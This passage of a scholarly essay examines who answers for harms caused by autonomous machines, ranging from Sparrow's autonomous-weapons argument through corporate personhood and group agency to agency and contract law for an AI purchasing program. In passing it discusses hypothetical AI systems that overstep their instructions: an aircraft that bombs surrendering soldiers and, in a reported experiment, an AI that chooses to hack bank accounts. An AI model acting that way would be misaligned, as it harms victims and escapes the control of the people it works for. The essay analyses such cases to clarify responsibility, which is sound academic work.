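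Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's version the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

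The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. A machine that learns can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

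Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the deaths it causes.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that something can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment must involve suffering. Destroying the aircraft would punish it only if it could suffer in a way that deserved sympathy, and if people would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. He does not foresee such a machine. If one existed, it would matter morally as much as a human soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose.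 The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

Sparrow holds that a war is fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, and compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to take the blame.

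The meaning of "autonomy" is a difficulty for Sparrow's argument. A machine's operating unattended does not relieve its commander of responsibility, and by Sparrow's own account neither does its unpredictability. Self-government in the philosophical sense might, but a machine that had it could itself be blamed. Sparrow needs a sense in between, in which the machine chooses but is not answerable for its choices. He thinks children show that this is possible, though he says the sense in which a machine "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious".

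### Who is to blame for the valves

If the purchasing program is a few lines of code that fail to distinguish single valves from boxes of 100, there is no responsibility gap, because somebody wrote the code carelessly or failed to check it against the catalogue.

Now suppose the program learns from results and has found that large orders earn discounts and keep the storeroom from running out. The software company had warned that the program might misjudge quantities, so on Sparrow's reasoning the company is not to blame. The manager who switched the program on never asked for 10,000 valves and could not have predicted the order. The program cannot be punished, so nobody seems to be left to answer for the order.

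The argument is weakest where it excuses the manager. She couldn't have predicted this order, but she had good reason to expect that the program would sooner or later buy far too much of something for less than $5,000. A cap on quantity would have prevented it. People normally answer for the kinds of harm they could foresee, even if the details surprise them. Matthias argues that statistics don't help to assign responsibility, because even if 97 percent of lifts perform almost perfectly, that doesn't guarantee against errors. But someone who knows that 3 percent go wrong and still leaves a lift unchecked has chosen to take a risk.

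If the manager had capped quantities and tested the program for months, and a freak order still got through, there might be nobody to blame. The company would write off $3,960 for the 9,900 surplus valves. Matthias accepts that this already happens with ordinary machines. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to reach it, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. Sparrow's demand that someone answer for the outcome is much more compelling when people die than when a company loses money.

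### Choosing to use the machine

Himmelreich (2019) denies the premise that commanders lack control over the harm. He defines control by how the outcome would differ depending on whether the commander gave the order. The outcome does not have to match what she ordered or hoped for. A killer who leaves it to chance which of two people dies is responsible for the death even if he hoped the other would die. Himmelreich restricts the claim to commanders who could have held the weapon back and would have avoided the risk by doing so.

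By this standard the manager controlled the valve order, because the program buys nothing while it is switched off. An electrician who could have refused to wire the office may have had the same kind of control, but nobody would blame him. They differ in what they knew or should have known, a condition Himmelreich deliberately sets aside. He removes one obstacle to holding commanders responsible, but whether a particular commander is to blame still depends on what she could have found out beforehand.

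Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reach a similar conclusion by turning the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. They hold Joseph Kony and the adults who helped him clearly responsible for killings by the children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. They argue that it is negligent to give people tools for a job they are not competent to do, even if they are nearly competent. In their view, nobody was fully responsible when two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. The parents had not armed their children or sent them to do anything. An autonomous weapon is much more like Kony's soldiers in this respect, because somebody deploys it.

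Sparrow also considers the candidates one at a time. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the problem can be solved within the military chain of command, where responsibility is distributed. In the valve example, the software company might have written a vague warning, the manager might have forgotten the cap, and the finance department might have paid without asking. Each would bear some blame. This is plausible, but several minor lapses may add up to much less blame than a serious harm seems to call for.

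*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, disputes the claim that opaque machines make accountability harder. It points out that human decisions under stress are opaque too, and that an AI system can record what information it considered and which options it rejected. Such records would help an investigator but would not help a commander foresee the attack, and Matthias's argument is about what people can predict.

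### Accepting the risk in advance

Simpson and Müller accept that machines can cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, but they deny Sparrow's premise that this makes the machines wrong to use. They compare the machines to a bridge. Engineers build it to a required degree of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level, and an official checks the work. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone being at fault, because making it stronger would have taken resources that could do more good elsewhere.

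Some products can only be judged over many uses. If a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, a single hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug meets the standard. Simpson and Müller add that the drug company may still owe that patient compensation. Owing compensation for a harm is different from deserving blame for it, and the law often treats the two separately.

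A low total number of deaths does not make a risk fair. In an example borrowed from earlier work, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. A second reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 1 + 10 = 11, yet this policy is objectionable because it endangers some people for the benefit of others. A third policy makes everyone safer, though not equally, by removing the risk for half the population and halving it for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths.

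Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could resemble the third policy. The side that uses them protects its own soldiers, and this is fair if civilians on the other side also face less risk than they would from human soldiers, and if that risk is as low as is technically feasible. They expect some autonomous weapons to meet these conditions, although they call it a deep and difficult question whether such weapons are likely to put civilians at more or less risk than human soldiers do. Their comparison takes the war as given, but a government whose soldiers are safe might go to war more often, and civilians could then be worse off even if each war killed fewer of them.

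The same reasoning works well for a purchasing program. If human clerks make a serious mistake in one order out of 100 and the program does so in one out of 1,000, the manufacturer can reasonably use the program and treat the occasional bad order as nobody's fault. But the manufacturer needs evidence for the program's error rate, and a single order provides very little.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, argue that a person can be responsible for a machine's act without having controlled that act. They propose that someone could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. This would ensure that somebody had to explain and make amends. It is less clear that the person would be guilty, just as someone who guarantees a friend's loan must repay it if the friend defaults but is not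 the one who defaulted.

The philosopher Peter Asaro would keep the control requirement and restrict the machines. *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016) reports his view that commanders should have to demonstrate full control of a system before using it in war. Asaro worries that commanders feel less responsible for weapons as the weapons become less predictable. If he is right, a signed agreement might give a victim's family someone to hold to account without making the commander more careful.

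John Danaher accepts the premises of the argument for responsibility gaps but has argued that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic, in that every option wrongs or fails somebody, and the person who chooses may carry the guilt for years. Letting a machine choose could spare people that guilt, for example when two equally sick patients need the last ventilator. This has some appeal where the options really are equally bad. But few decisions are like that, and an organisation that wants to avoid blame has a motive to describe its ordinary failures as tragic choices.

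### How people assign blame in practice

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran five online experiments on how people judge such cases, reported in March 2026 in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They recruited nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on measures including how far it caused the losses and how much it was to blame. The scores did not have to add up to 100.

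In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions, which differed in how much the AI decided for itself. The table gives the average ratings. The effect size is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| What the user asked for | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Effect size | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Effect size |
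|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking the bank | 62 | 82 | 0.52 | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| Money | 80 | 51 | 0.69 | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| Nothing (he only mentioned his political plans) | 78 | 48 | 0.58 | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

Ratings shifted sharply towards the AI once it chose the method. They barely changed further when it also chose the goal, although that gave it much more autonomy.

Another experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a man decided on his own to hack the bank. Participants gave him an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. They apparently apply a higher standard to people, or doubt that a machine can be fully to blame.

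Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants continued to hold human beings causally responsible. But Matthias and Sparrow were asking who deserves blame, which a survey of whom people blame cannot settle. If it could, the AI's rating of 74 would make it blameworthy, which Matthias and Sparrow would both reject. In the experiment that added the system's developer, the developer had either skipped adequate security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated this developer about as much a cause as the AI when the AI had chosen the method. Matthias and Sparrow already agree that careless makers are to blame, so testing their argument would require a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution.

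The results may be a better guide to how a jury would react, since courts often rely on common sense about causes. They suggest that a lawyer's description of the machine could matter a good deal. In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user made the same vague request for money as before, but his average blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. The two groups took part in separate experiments and differed in average age by almost eight years, which might explain some of the gap. If the effect is real, a manufacturer could look less blameworthy for 10,000 valves by describing its purchasing program as several programs.

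## Corporations as artificial agents and legal persons

The manufacturer has no more of a mind than its purchasing program, but as a company it can buy valves, owe money for them and lose a lawsuit if it doesn't pay. Lawyers and philosophers have tried for centuries to explain how this is possible, and some philosophers think the explanation also applies to AI.

### Acting for a bridge

Thomas Hobbes set out a theory of representation in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he defines a person as someone whose words or actions count as his own or as those of whoever or whatever he represents. He took the idea from the theatre, since *persona* was the Latin word for an actor's mask. In his terms, the actor speaks words that the author owns. A steward with authority to buy timber binds his master to pay for it, as if the master had made the bargain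 himself. If the steward also buys a horse, the master owes nothing for it, and the seller should have checked how far the steward's authority went.

Hobbes thought that almost anything could have a representative. A church, a hospital or a bridge can have an overseer who acts for it. The bridge cannot authorise him, so his authority to pay for repairs comes from the people who own or govern it. This is possible only under a government, because without one nobody would own the bridge.

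For Hobbes, a crowd becomes one person by having one representative. If that representative is an assembly, he argued that the majority speaks for everyone, because opposing votes cancel out and leave only the majority's surplus.

The purchasing program places orders all day but owns nothing, which makes it almost the opposite of the bridge. The bridge does nothing, but it has someone to act in its name and perhaps a fund for repairs.

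### Salomon's boot company

In 1892 Aron Salomon, a bootmaker for over thirty years, sold his London business to a company he had just formed. The law required seven shareholders, so his wife, a daughter and four sons took one share each, and Salomon ended up with the other 20,001. The price was over £39,000, which one judge later attributed to "the sanguine expectations of a fond owner". The company paid £10,000 of it in debentures. These loans were secured on the company's assets, so they ranked ahead of its ordinary debts.

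Strikes and a slump in the boot trade soon ruined the company. Once an outside lender had been repaid, about £1,055 remained, and Salomon claimed it as the owner of the debentures. That would leave nothing for the unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733.

The trial judge held that the company was merely Salomon's agent, so he had to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal also ruled against him, and one of its judges wrote that Parliament had wanted seven members with minds of their own, not one man's puppets. Salomon won in the House of Lords in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, decided in November 1896 and reported in 1897. Lord Halsbury reasoned that if the company was a legal entity, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and if it wasn't, there was nothing there to be anybody's agent. Lord Macnaghten held that the company was "at law a different person altogether" from the people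 who had formed it. He thought the creditors had only themselves to blame, because they had known they were dealing with a limited company.

The company became a person because seven people signed a document and registered it. None of the judges in the House of Lords asked whether the company could believe or intend anything. Lawmakers created this status so that people could invest in a business without risking everything they owned, and the creditors bore the cost.

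### Whose acts and knowledge count

A company acts through its agents, so the law needs rules of attribution to determine whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. The leading case is *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), which the Privy Council in London decided on appeal from New Zealand.

In 1990 a group tried to take over Euro-National Corporation, a cash-rich New Zealand company, and to pay for its shares with the company's own money. They needed NZ$18.2 million in temporary funding to buy 49 percent of it. Two of the group worked for Meridian, a Hong Kong investment company, and took the money from funds they managed there. This briefly made Meridian a large shareholder in Euro-National. New Zealand law required a company to disclose such a holding once it knew of it. Meridian disclosed nothing, and neither its managing director nor its board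 knew about the purchase. The only people at Meridian recorded as knowing were the two who had made it, Koo, who was the chief investment officer, and a portfolio manager.

New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that Meridian knew because Koo was its "directing mind and will", the traditional phrase for a person so senior that his thoughts are the company's. The Privy Council agreed that Meridian knew but gave a different reason. Lord Hoffmann described three kinds of rule:

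- Primary rules come from the company's constitution and from company law. They might provide, for example, that a vote of the board is a decision of the company.
- General rules come from the law of agency, under which an employee's authorised purchase is the company's purchase.
- Special rules are for exceptional cases, in which the other two would defeat the purpose of a particular law. The court then works out whose act or knowledge that law was aimed at.

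The disclosure law would have achieved little if companies could avoid it by keeping their boards ignorant. The Privy Council therefore held that a company knows about shares it holds when the person who bought them with its authority knows, so it did not matter whether Koo was the company's directing mind.

The same approach can also protect a company. Lord Hoffmann pointed out that if an employee with authority to drive a lorry kills someone by driving recklessly, it does not follow that the company is guilty of manslaughter. He said in *Meridian* that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. Worthington (2015), in *Agents Behaving Badly*, treats all the rules of attribution as answers to one question, which is whose act or state of mind was meant to count in law as the company's for the purpose at hand.

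Oxford Law Blogs (2021) objects that this makes the law unpredictable, because a company may not find out until it is in court whether an employee's knowledge counts as its own. This is a real drawback, but fixed rules have one too, since a company can organise itself to avoid them.

Suppose a supplier warns the manufacturer that a batch of valves is defective, but the warning goes to the purchasing program, which files it, and no employee reads it. The judges in *Meridian* were deciding which human being's knowledge counted as the company's, so the case does not settle whether the manufacturer knew. Lord Hoffmann's reasoning suggests that it might have, because a law requiring companies to act on safety warnings would be pointless if they could avoid it by sending the warnings to software that no employee checked.

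Criminal law has been slower to move away from the directing mind. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but no one was ever held legally responsible to a degree that seemed fitting. The company's manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not prove that any one person at the top was guilty.

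Britain has since relaxed the test. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, from December 2023 a company could be guilty of an economic crime that a senior manager committed, even if the manager was not its directing mind. rradar reports that since 29 June 2026 the rule has applied to every offence a company can commit, provided the manager was acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The rule still requires an individual manager who committed the offence, so it helps little where the fault is spread among many people, as on the ferry, or where a program acted and no manager broke the law.

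### Reasons of its own

These rules explain how the law treats a company. Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can deserve moral blame. His argument depends on what he called a corporate internal decision structure, which consists of an organisation chart showing who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the company's. Those rules usually include the company's established policies.

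French's example was Gulf Oil joining a uranium cartel. Suppose three executives vote for it, one because he wants a bonus, another because he is afraid of the chairman, and the third because he has misread a report. None of those is Gulf Oil's reason for joining. But if they vote by the proper procedure, and joining fits an established policy of raising profits from uranium, French thought we could truthfully describe the same event as Gulf Oil joining the cartel with the intention of raising its profits, even though none of the three executives has that intention.

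One can accept the description and still doubt that it reports an intention. For example, the rules of a chess club might let us say that the club resigned the match, although only its captain decided anything. It is also unclear which policy counts. A company's handbook might list safety as the top priority while all its managers neglect it. French could answer that the real policy is whichever one guides decisions, but a sceptic will say that this is just a summary of what the managers want.

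### A committee that contradicts itself

List and Philip Pettit gave a better reason to think that a group's views can differ from its members'. Suppose three managers at the manufacturer have to decide whether to buy valves now. They agree that the company should buy if and only if its stock is about to run out and the price is fair. They vote on whether the stock is about to run out, whether the price is fair, and whether to buy.

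| | Is stock about to run out? | Is the price fair? | Should we buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each manager's views are consistent, the majority holds that stock is running out, that the price is fair, and that the company should not buy, which breaks the rule that all three accepted. This inconsistency, known as the discursive dilemma, is a problem for Hobbes's idea that an assembly can simply speak with the voice of the greater number.

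The committee could vote only on the two premises and accept the conclusion that follows, but then it would buy even though two of its three members are against buying. If it voted only on the conclusion, it wouldn't buy, but it couldn't explain why, because a majority rejects each possible reason for not buying.

The committee might also vote on a third premise, such as whether the supplier is reliable. If Ana doubts only the supplier, Ben only the price and Cara only that stock is low, each premise passes by two votes to one. A committee that votes on the premises will therefore buy the valves, although all three members think it should not.

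List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it has to accept whatever consistent opinions its members hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. To be consistent, a group has to let its answer to one question depend on its answers to others.

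The questions may also come up months apart. If the committee decides in January that stock is running out and in February that the price is fair, it is committed to buying in March, whatever most members then think. Others would find it very hard to do business with an organisation that ignored such commitments.

This shows that one cannot always work out a group's view on a question by asking its members about that question. It does not follow that a committee has a mind, since a spreadsheet could apply the same procedure. The difference between a group's view and its members' views also makes blame harder to assign. In the example with three premises, everyone answered honestly and nobody wanted the valves. List would look for people who had carried out the decision, authorised it, or designed the procedure. The managers agreed to the procedure, so they bear some of the blame.

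### Extending the argument to AI

List thinks companies really are agents. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating it as pursuing profit, and theorists of international relations often treat states in a similar way. List argues that if our best explanation of something's behaviour has to treat it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. This test excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, and even workers on strike, because the agents in a strike are still the individual workers. A doubter could say that economists treat firms as agents only because nobody has time to trace what every employee was thinking, which would weaken List's argument.

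List defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, has other states representing how it would like them to be, and can act on the two together. He treats passing Dennett's test of prediction only as evidence that something meets these conditions. The conditions don't depend on what an agent is made of, so human beings can meet them with neurons, companies with people and procedures, and robots with electronics. He even suggests that companies are a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social.

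List argues that to be responsible, an agent must meet the usual conditions of knowledge and control and also be able to make moral judgements and respond to them. He thinks a well-organised company can meet these requirements. Its ethics committee or compliance department can judge that a plan is wrong and get the company to drop it. Pettit calls such an organisation "conversable", because outsiders can give it moral reasons and get reasons in return. List thinks a machine could be conversable in principle, but does not claim that any machine is yet.

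He concludes from this that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, such as medicine or driving, only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take over full responsibility. Either arrangement may need to be backed by assets or insurance. To build a system that is fit to be held responsible, engineers could program moral rules into it, which are easier to check but extremely hard to write in full. They could also train it on examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but makes the system harder to verify.

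In practice, nearly everyone would choose the transfer, because regulators have no agreed test for moral agency in a machine, while almost any solvent company could serve as the representative. The condition would then mostly ensure that somebody pays, which is useful but doesn't require the machine to be a moral agent.

Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, argues that artificial agents should get rights similar to those we give groups if they meet the same conditions. These are rationality, the ability to interact with others, responsibility and personhood. Rationality is not sufficient by itself, because even a thermostat may pass a test of rationality by heating a room from 15 to 25 degrees. Laukyte thinks it would be inconsistent to give rights to groups but refuse them to artificial agents that also qualify.

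*Salomon* counts against the view that legal personhood depends on agency, because the law did not require Salomon's company to pass a test of agency before giving it rights. A company with no staff and no business, existing only as an entry in a register, is as much a legal person as General Motors. Refusing the same status to an intelligent machine may be unwise, but it is consistent, because companies do not receive that status for their intelligence.

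In her 2024 international relations article *AI and the future of IR*, Toni Erskine accepts that organisations can be moral agents but denies that today's machines are. She distinguishes individual human beings, institutional moral agents such as states, and synthetic moral agents, which would be machines and do not yet exist. A moral agent in her sense must be able to deliberate, understand the likely effects of its actions, evaluate its own reasons and act accordingly, but it need not be good. She argues that current systems, from ChatGPT to an armed robotic sentry tested on the border between North and South Korea, lack the "reflexive autonomy" this requires and are therefore tools of the people and states that use them.

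Erskine also warns against taking human beings as the model for every agent. Some scholars have tried to defend the agency of states by arguing that states are conscious, which assumes that a state must resemble a person in every respect. A synthetic moral agent might not resemble us either, and people who expect it to may misjudge what it is. Those who think such an agent already exists may stop seeing themselves as responsible for what they do with their tools.

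### People, assets and fines

Companies differ from AI systems in at least three ways that affect how well the comparison works.

A company consists of people. Its accountant can refuse to sign the accounts, and its engineers can resign or go to a newspaper. A company may be conversable only because its members are, and a machine has no members who could give it that ability. List replies that different mechanisms can produce the same ability. He also notes that people are part of a company but only build and run a machine, so a machine's decisions may be even more independent of ours. This supports his claim that the machine is a separate agent. It also makes the machine harder to influence, because much of the law's influence on a company comes from its power over the people inside.

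A company also owns property, which it can use to pay its debts. A legislature could let machines own property too, but a machine could pay only as much as it owned. Suppose the purchasing program were a legal person with $1,000 in the bank, and it alone owed the $4,000 for the valves. The supplier would collect $1,000 and, much like Salomon's creditors, lose the rest, because the manufacturer would owe nothing.

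Courts can also fine a company. Sparrow would not call this punishment, since a company cannot suffer. Fines are still useful, because managers want to keep their jobs and shareholders want their dividends. A program might also respond to fines if it were built to conserve its own money and learn from its losses, but one with a fixed reorder rule would pay the fine and repeat the order.

In her conference slides *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson sorts candidates for rights and obligations by two tests: whether they can know and carry out the law, and whether they are unique and vulnerable. Most people and many companies pass both. Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, pass only the first, as would an AI system that could apply the law. An animal passes only the second, which gives it a claim to welfare but no legal duties. Bryson also puts "badly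 designed AI" in this group, giving the example of a system with no autosave, presumably because it could be lost for good. On this view, legal punishment would have little effect on the purchasing program, because anyone who deleted it could restore it from a backup.

### Electronic persons

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for somebody else's benefit. One worry was that it could not compensate the beneficiary if it managed the money badly, and he suggested that insurance might cover this. Another was that it might lack the judgement to handle unforeseen situations. He separately considered whether an AI might one day claim constitutional rights for its own sake.

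List similarly divides rights into derivative and non-derivative ones. A right is derivative if it is justified by its benefits to others, as when a university may own buildings because that helps it to teach. Human rights are non-derivative because people matter in themselves, and List thinks that only something with at least the potential for consciousness could have such rights. So the case for making an AI system a legal person depends on whether doing so would benefit people and perhaps animals. He suspects that it would not while such systems have only limited autonomy.

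In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" who would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Supporters said this would put robots on a par with companies and allow each robot to have its own insurance. The roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines.

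In a 2018 open letter to the European Commission, more than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields opposed making robots legal persons. They argued that a company was the wrong model because human beings represent and direct a company, and would not do so for a robot made into a legal person. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself declared that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

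List answers Sharkey's complaint by pointing out that directors are still responsible for what they did even though their company is a legal person. This is true of blame but not of debt, because Salomon's company was made a separate person so that Salomon would not have to pay its debts. A robot's owner could benefit in the same way.

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected mainly that electronic persons would be hard to hold to account for violating other people's rights, and that people could use them as shields against liability. They accepted that a legislature could create such persons, but saw no moral need for it. Bryson had argued earlier that we should avoid building machines to which we would owe anything. Compulsory insurance could meet part of the objection by ensuring that victims were paid. But a robot doesn't have to be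 a person to be insured, any more than a car does, so the need for insurance is not a reason to create electronic persons.

### A company with nobody in it

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that software in the United States might not need a new legal status, because company law could already give it much of what a person has. His method uses a limited liability company, a flexible kind of business whose members can write most of its rules themselves. It has four main steps:

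1. Someone sets up such a company and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers money or other property to the company.
4. She leaves, so that the company has no members.

The company would still be a legal person, and the program would in effect run it, much as an overseer acts for Hobbes's bridge. The last step is the weak point, because the laws that govern these companies commonly dissolve one that has had no members for some time. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement could override this, but other lawyers read the statutes differently, and a judge might well refuse to accept that legislators meant to allow a company with nobody in it. The method is harder to use with ordinary corporations. In Delaware, for example, their directors must be human beings.

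Several US states have banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 ban also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising AI personhood.

Such bans might not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is the company, not the program. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 proposed to declare that AI systems are not sentient and cannot be legal persons, and also to stop them from owning property or serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. A ban on AI managers would come much closer to stopping the method, although a company could appoint a human manager who approved whatever the program decided.

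## Contracts and liability when machines act for people

The supplier of the 10,000 valves wants its $4,000 and needs to know who has to pay, not whether the purchasing program has a mind or ought to be a legal person. Judges had human representatives in mind when they worked out most of the rules on paying for what somebody else did, so it helps to begin with a human buyer.

### How one person binds another

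Legal agency requires both sides' consent and the principal's control, so giving someone money in the hope of benefiting from what they do does not make that person an agent. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a woman sued over an email, published on a website, that accused her of owning looted paintings. One defendant was the site's commercial sponsor, which had given the operator $8,000. The judges all agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's actions, because it had no right to control what the site published.

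An agent owes loyalty in return for the power to act in someone else's name. Under the rules the American Law Institute summarises, a company's buyer may not take payments from a supplier for sending it orders, compete with her employer, or use company property for her own purposes. Her employer can permit these things, but only after she has disclosed the relevant facts. She must also follow lawful instructions and stay within her authority.

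She has actual authority to place an order if she reasonably believes, from what the manufacturer has said or done, that it wants her to. She has apparent authority if the supplier reasonably believes, from what the manufacturer has said or done, that she has actual authority. Either kind of authority binds the manufacturer.

Two of DeMott's cases show how far apparent authority reaches. A railway company sold scrap railcars to a man whose check for more than $115,000 bounced. He had an email address at another firm, Recovery Express, so the railway sued that firm. It lost in 2006 because, if an email address were enough to establish authority, a night watchman who had one could sign the same contracts as the president. In 1917, singers won a case against Thomas Edison's record company, whose agent had hired them for recitals on the usual terms. The company had privately told him to promise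 payment only out of each recital's revenue, but the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction.

An employer must also pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause within the scope of their employment. This includes harm by a driver who hits a pedestrian while delivering valves, but not by one who does so during an independent activity that serves no purpose of the employer's, which lawyers call a frolic.

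Suppose the human buyer has permission to spend up to $5,000 per order and buys 10,000 valves by mistake. Her actual authority is doubtful, since she could hardly have thought the manufacturer wanted 100 times what it needed. But the supplier received an ordinary order from the person who usually places them, so she probably had apparent authority, and the manufacturer would have to pay. The manufacturer could then hold her responsible for breaking her instructions.

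### Why a program is an instrument

DeMott, chief drafter of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, explains that only a legal person can be an agent or a principal. A child can be an agent, and can even make contracts for an adult that would not bind the child, but a computer program cannot be an agent because it cannot hold rights or owe duties. Agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. The Restatement limits this view to "at present", and Powell expects truly autonomous systems to test that view.

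The valve order is therefore the manufacturer's own act, so there is no need to ask whether the program had authority. The order was under the spending limit, but this makes little difference to the supplier's claim because the limit is a control inside the manufacturer's business.

This can leave the manufacturer worse off than if it had employed a person. Suppose a fault in the program let an order for $5,200 go out without approval. If a human buyer had sent it, the manufacturer could argue that she had exceeded her authority, and it would have a good case if the supplier knew about the limit. The manufacturer can't make that argument about a program. DeMott writes that a malfunction has the same consequences for the user as one in any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated it, and that it is not comparable to an employee's frolic (leaving the job to pursue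 personal purposes). The manufacturer would have to argue instead that the order was a mistake the supplier should have noticed.

An agent's duty of loyalty is harder to replace when a program does the buying. The company that sells a manufacturer its purchasing program might take money from a valve maker and adjust the program to favour that maker's valves. A human buyer who did this would have broken her duty to her employer. The program owes no duties, and the software company may not be the manufacturer's agent if it only sold a product and never agreed to act under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer would then need to show that the company had broken a promise in the software contract or had deceived it.

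### Contracts that no person reviews

Courts mostly decide whether a contract exists by looking at what each side's words and conduct would have conveyed to a reasonable person. Leaving everything to a program, whether one party does it or both, is therefore less of a problem than the phrase "meeting of minds", often used to describe a contract, suggests. Legislators have removed most of the remaining doubt about whether such contracts are valid.

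Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Under section 14, two parties' programs can make a contract with each other even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A program can also make a contract with a human being. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

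The Act calls such programs "electronic agents", but the comments describe them as tools. One example closely resembles the valve case. A computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain stock information issues a purchase order in its owner's name, and the order counts as the owner's. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

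Section 10 deals with errors, and the comments give the example of a buyer who wants 100 widgets but orders 1,000. If the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. So if the supplier had promised to query any order more than ten times the usual size and didn't, the manufacturer could probably cancel the valve order. An individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's program can also cancel, provided the program gave no chance to correct it and the individual acts promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. This second rule would not help the manufacturer, because it protects only human beings from their own errors.

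The ordinary law of mistake covers everything else. American courts generally release a party from a contract because of its own mistake only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the bargain materially worse, and was not a risk that the party had taken on. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. The manufacturer might meet these conditions if it had bought 100 valves a month from the same supplier for ten years. If it was one of thousands of customers, some of whom want 10,000 valves, the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake. A court might also decide that a company that lets a program buy without review has accepted the risk of orders like this one.

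The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. The text and guide that UNCITRAL (2025), as the commission is known, published the following year expressly cover programs whose output is not fixed by their input, which includes most current AI. The rules work in stages:

- A contract is not invalid merely because no human being reviewed the steps that led to it.
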